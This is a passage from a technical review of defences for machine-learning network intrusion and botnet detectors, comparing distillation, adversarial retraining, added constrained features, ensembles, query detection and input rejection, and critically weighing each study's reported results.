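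| Detector | Unaltered flows detected | Altered flows detected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forest | 96.8% | 25.7% |
| Retrained forest | 97.0% | 49.9% |
| Distilled forest | 97.5% | 51.5% |

The distilled forest clearly beat the plain one on 759 of the 810 altered sets and came close to it on the other 51. Its average detection rate ranged from 46% to 61% across the nine step sizes, compared with 11% to 45% for the plain forest. Precision on unaltered traffic rose slightly, from 97.7% to 98.0%. Training took an average of 87 seconds instead of 32, which hardly matters for a model that a company retrains only occasionally.

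The distilled forest still misses about half of the altered flows and beats simple retraining by less than two percentage points. The tests covered only fixed increases, not an attacker who searches for flows the forest misses, as the group's reinforcement-learning agents did a year later.

Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack had already broken the original distillation defence for neural networks. Debicha, Bauwens and colleagues (2022) write in *TAD* that it is unclear whether the forest version would withstand strong attacks.

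The vote shares may not explain the whole improvement. The first forest votes on the flows it trained on, and a forest usually agrees strongly with labels it has already seen, so most of the new labels are probably close to 0 or 1. The second forest also has unusual settings, with 1,352 trees that consider half of the 20 features at each split, while the first forest considers only about four. Apruzzese and colleagues didn't test a forest with the second one's settings on the ordinary labels, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the new labels and how much from the settings.

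### Removing the features an attacker can change

An attacker can't exploit a feature that the detector doesn't use, so Apruzzese and colleagues trained a random forest without duration, bytes sent, bytes received and packet count. On unaltered traffic, removing these features lowered the detection rate from 96.8% to 89.7% and precision from 97.7% to 85.0%. False alarms rose from about 22 to roughly 160 for every 1,000 malicious flows. The increase would be larger on a real network, where benign flows are more common than in this test.

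They didn't report how this forest did under attack, and it may not have been fully protected. They listed only those four features as removed, but five others depend on them, including bytes per second and total bytes. Those five would still change whenever an attacker altered the flow. Removing them as well would probably reduce precision even further, because the CTU-13 forests rely heavily on most of them.

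### Retraining on adversarial examples

Adversarial retraining adds altered malicious examples to the training data with their correct labels. Simonetto and colleagues generated these examples with MoEvA2, the search method that obeys the feature constraints. For each training example, they added the valid altered version that the model misclassified most confidently. They then ran MoEvA2 against the retrained model with four times the distance limit they had used for retraining.

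The table shows MoEvA2's success rate with this defence, with a second defence that adds new features, and with both:

| Defence | Network, loans | Network, CTU-13 | Forest, loans | Forest, CTU-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 100% | 41.5% | 5.41% |
| Retraining | 85.2% | 0.8% | 3.9% | 4.67% |
| Added features | 80.4% | 0% | 19.7% | 6.63% |
| Both | 77.4% | Not tested | 0.8% | 4.67% |

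After retraining, the CTU-13 neural network failed on about three of the 389 botnet examples, down from all of them. Successful attacks on the random forest fell from about 21 to 18, a change too small to mean much because the attack search makes random choices. Retraining helped the neural network far more than the forest on CTU-13, but the reverse was true for loan applications, so the benefit is hard to predict for a new detector.

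The team tested the retrained models against the same attack that had produced their training examples. On loan applications, it also tested them against a different attack. Retraining the network on examples from C-PGD, the weaker, gradient-based attack, reduced MoEvA2's success rate only from 97.5% to 94.9%. Retraining on MoEvA2's examples cut C-PGD's success rate from 9.85% to 2.7%. Training on a weak attack may therefore give little protection against a strong one.

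Retraining may also slow an attack without stopping it. MoEvA2 needed about 100 rounds to succeed on 84% of examples against the defended loan networks, compared with 12 against the undefended one. On CTU-13, 100 rounds were too few to succeed on most examples even without a defence. If retraining slowed the search there more than tenfold, a test that stopped at 1,000 rounds could show a very low success rate for a network that was still vulnerable, and nobody has reported a longer run.

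Simonetto and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the retrained models raised. Training on adversarial examples can badly damage a detector, as it did with TabNet in the team's 2024 benchmark.

### Adding features with fixed relations

The added-features defence gives attacks more rules to obey. Simonetto and colleagues took pairs of important features that the attacker can change and calculated a new yes-or-no feature from each pair:

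$$f_e(x) = (\bar{f}_1 \le x_1) \oplus (\bar{f}_2 \le x_2)$$

Here $\bar{f}_1$ and $\bar{f}_2$ are the two features' averages in the training data. ⊕ means "exactly one of the two", so $f_e$ is 1 if one feature is at or above its average and the other is below. For the 756 features of the aggregated CTU-13 data, their formula apparently allows 171 pairs, built from 19 features.

In a made-up example, the average time window has 50 packets and 4,000 bytes. The new feature is 1 for a window with 60 packets and 3,000 bytes, because only the packet count is above average. If an attack raises the bytes to 5,000, both values are above average, and the new feature must change to 0 for the vector to remain valid.

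The relation has no useful gradient, so a gradient attack can't follow it. It reduced C-PGD's success to zero on loan applications and stopped MoEvA2 completely on the CTU-13 neural network. On the CTU-13 random forest, MoEvA2 had about five more successes than before, which may be chance. The team reports that the extra features left performance on unaltered data about the same.

The 0% result probably overstates the protection. On a real network, the defender's software would calculate the added features from the traffic, so they would always be correct. Only an attacker who edits feature vectors has to calculate them correctly. Simonetto and colleagues report no test of a search that recalculated the added features after every change, as FENCE does with its linked features. The new features might still help by giving the detector more information, but the test can't separate that benefit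 from the extra difficulty of editing the vector.

### Training on examples that break the rules

Valid adversarial examples take longer to produce than invalid ones and require writing down the feature constraints first. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked whether a defender could train on invalid examples instead. They trained neural networks on examples from plain PGD, none of which satisfied the CTU-13 constraints, then attacked the networks with FENCE. For comparison, they trained other networks on examples from FENCE.

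| Family | Training | AUC without an attack | Robust accuracy against FENCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | Ordinary | 97.5% | 0% |
| Neris | With PGD | 97.3% | 100% |
| Neris | With FENCE | 96.6% | 100% |
| Virut | Ordinary | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Virut | With PGD | 78.8% | 100% |
| Virut | With FENCE | 71.9% | 100% |
| Rbot | Ordinary | 63.5% | 84.9% |
| Rbot | With PGD | 63.5% | 100% |
| Rbot | With FENCE | 59.6% | 100% |

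The invalid examples protected the networks as well as the valid ones did, and reduced ordinary performance less. The paper's text gives slightly different figures in places, such as 99.7% for the best robust accuracy, but the conclusion is the same.

The shortcut did much worse on other kinds of data. For text, the invalid examples had misspelled words, while the realistic attack replaced words with synonyms. For Windows malware, the realistic attack changed working program files. The table shows robust accuracy against the realistic attacks:

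| Task | No defence | Trained on invalid examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

Using up to four times as many invalid examples didn't close the gap for either text or malware.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the difference by how closely the invalid examples resemble the realistic ones. They compared the changes each attack made using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point in the same direction and 0 when the directions are unrelated. The similarity between PGD and FENCE was 0.88 to 0.97 on the botnet data, while the similarity between PGD and the realistic attack on malware was only 0.39. Both botnet attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent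 on port 443, so a network that learns not to rely on that feature would resist both.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The text attacks also pointed in similar directions (scores of 0.89 and 0.92) and made changes of similar size, yet the invalid text examples helped only a little. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that the realistic text examples were more varied and covered areas the invalid ones did not.

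Some of the contrast may come from the training methods, which also differed. The botnet networks trained on newly generated examples throughout, whereas the team retrained the malware detector, a random forest, only once, partly with examples made against a neural network.

The Neris result is the most informative for CTU-13, because that network was good at detecting bots before the attack and failed completely under it. The ordinary Rbot network was already weak before the attack, so its rise to 100% is much less informative.

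All three results also depend on a single attack, FENCE, which tries only a narrow set of changes. MoEvA2 would have been an obvious second test, but the team, which used it to harden the malware detector, did not use it to attack the botnet-detection networks.

### Making several models agree

An altered flow that fools one model may not fool another. Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks mainly changed packet timing, combined three types of neural network and labelled a flow benign only if all three classified it as benign. They tested this defence on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, not CTU-13.

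In the tests where the task was to separate malicious from benign traffic, the attacks succeeded between 8% and 14% of the time against the combined detector, about 17 percentage points lower, on average, than against the single networks. Fewer than 1% of attacks with botnet flows succeeded.

Because all three networks must agree that traffic is benign, a false alarm from any one of them becomes a false alarm for the whole detector. The combined detector had a precision of 96.4%, and the team describes its overall performance as very close to that of the single networks. Running three networks also takes more computing power than running one.

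The team then retrained all the networks on about 3.5 million adversarial examples, made with three versions of the fast gradient method. Again, these examples weren't necessarily valid flows. The retraining helped modestly. The paper reports that the attacks' average success rate dropped to 5.78%, but its chart shows a drop of 5.78 percentage points, to about 17%.

Retraining raised the average success rate of attacks on the combined detector from about 11% to 12%, mainly because one attack that estimates the gradient from repeated queries became more effective. About 82% of the older examples that had fooled the detector still fooled it after retraining.

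Retraining also reduced its precision to 94.3%, while its detection rate stayed near 95.5%. That implies a rise in the false positive rate from 0.7% to about 1.1%, or roughly 60% more false alarms.

### Spotting the attacker's queries

Several attacks work by sending many slightly different versions of the same flow and observing which get through. Zhang and colleagues tried to detect this pattern. Their system uses a small neural network to compress each flow to three numbers, so that similar flows are close together, and keeps up to 500 recent flows for each source address. If a new flow is unusually close to its 200 nearest neighbours, the system treats it as part of an attack and can block the address.

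This defence caught four of the five attacks at the 201st query and the fifth by the 208th. Together with retraining, it reduced the attacks' average success rate to about 5%. Most of the remaining successes were infiltration flows, which the detectors usually missed even when unaltered. On CICIDS2017, an older dataset, the combined defences stopped every attack except those that used infiltration flows.

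The defence can't act before the 201st query, so it can't stop attackers who succeed sooner. The reinforcement-learning agents on CTU-13 needed an average of 2.4 tries. The defence also can't stop an attacker who practises on a private substitute model and never queries the detector. The researchers warn that an attacker could mix queries with unrelated traffic, so they chose a larger store of flows, but they report no test of it.

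The system raised no false alarms in a simulated stream of normal traffic, but the researchers built that stream from their training set, apparently without keeping each machine's traffic separate. A single computer that checks for email every minute produces far more repetitive traffic than a mixture of flows from hundreds of machines, so the false-alarm rate on real traffic could be higher.

### Rejecting suspicious inputs

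Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and adds a second model to detect tampering. For *TAD*, Debicha and colleagues copied parts of an intrusion detector's neural network, trained each copy to tell adversarial examples from ordinary inputs, and combined the copies' decisions. Using several copies instead of one helped more when the original detector processed information in parallel branches than when it used a single chain of layers.

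A company can add this defence to a detector already in use without retraining the detector. Debicha and colleagues also argue that recognising an altered input is easier than labelling it correctly. Their tests included attacks that the added models hadn't trained on.

Their attacker knows everything about the original detector but nothing about the added models. They consider this realistic because there is no standard defence for an attacker to expect. This assumption leaves out an attacker who tries to fool the detector and the added models at once. Kumar and colleagues designed NetDiffuser to get past a filter of this kind.

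Debicha and colleagues score the added models by their detection rate, which does not count the ordinary flows that the models wrongly reject. On a busy network, those rejections could be the models' main drawback.

Another defence is to withhold uncertain predictions. In *Comprehensive Botnet Detection by Mitigating Adversarial Attacks*, Yumlembam, Issac and colleagues (2024) retrained botnet detectors on adversarial examples and then added conformal prediction, which compares each new flow with labelled examples to determine which labels are plausible. If the evidence doesn't clearly favour one label, the system rejects the prediction and an analyst can investigate.

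The added step rejected 58.2% of the wrong predictions on the ISCX botnet dataset and 98.9% on the ISOT botnet dataset. ISCX includes Neris, Rbot and Virut, three of the families in CTU-13, so the ISCX figure is probably the better guide to how well the step would work on CTU-13.

A system that rejected every prediction would score 100% on this measure, so the result is useful only alongside the share of correct predictions that were also rejected. Conformal prediction's statistical guarantee also assumes that new flows come from the same source as the comparison examples, and a deliberately altered flow doesn't meet that assumption.

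### Do some kinds of model resist better?

Choosing a more robust type of model would avoid the need for a separate defence. Raj and colleagues compared three types in 2026 and recommended a convolutional neural network, which withstood small changes far better than a random forest. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, ranked between the two.

The models' names are misleading. The "convolutional" network consists of six fully connected layers, with no convolutional ones. The LSTM received each flow as a single step, although LSTMs are designed for sequences. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether convolution or memory makes a detector more robust.

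Raj and colleagues call one of their robustness scores CLEVER, after a method that estimates the smallest change needed to fool a given model. But their formula averages the distances between flows of the same class without using the model, so the score can't show that one architecture is more robust than another.

The results by attack type may be more useful, because an average over all types hides large differences. Under evasion attacks, the F1 score fell by up to 78% for scans and other reconnaissance, but by only 0.04% for password guessing.

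Results on CTU-13 don't support a general preference for neural networks over forests. Fixed increases defeated forests more easily, but MoEvA2 did better against a neural network. The type of neural network also matters, since CAA's longest search defeated three of five and barely affected the other two.

Network depth has no simple relationship to robustness either. In elShehaby and Matrawy's 2025 experiment, the network with five hidden layers was the easiest to fool, yet Raj and colleagues recommend one with six. The two studies used different data and budgets, so they don't directly contradict each other.

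Raj and colleagues attacked the two neural networks using each network's own gradient, but they attacked the forest only with examples made against the convolutional network. A direct search against the forest might have found smaller changes that fool it.
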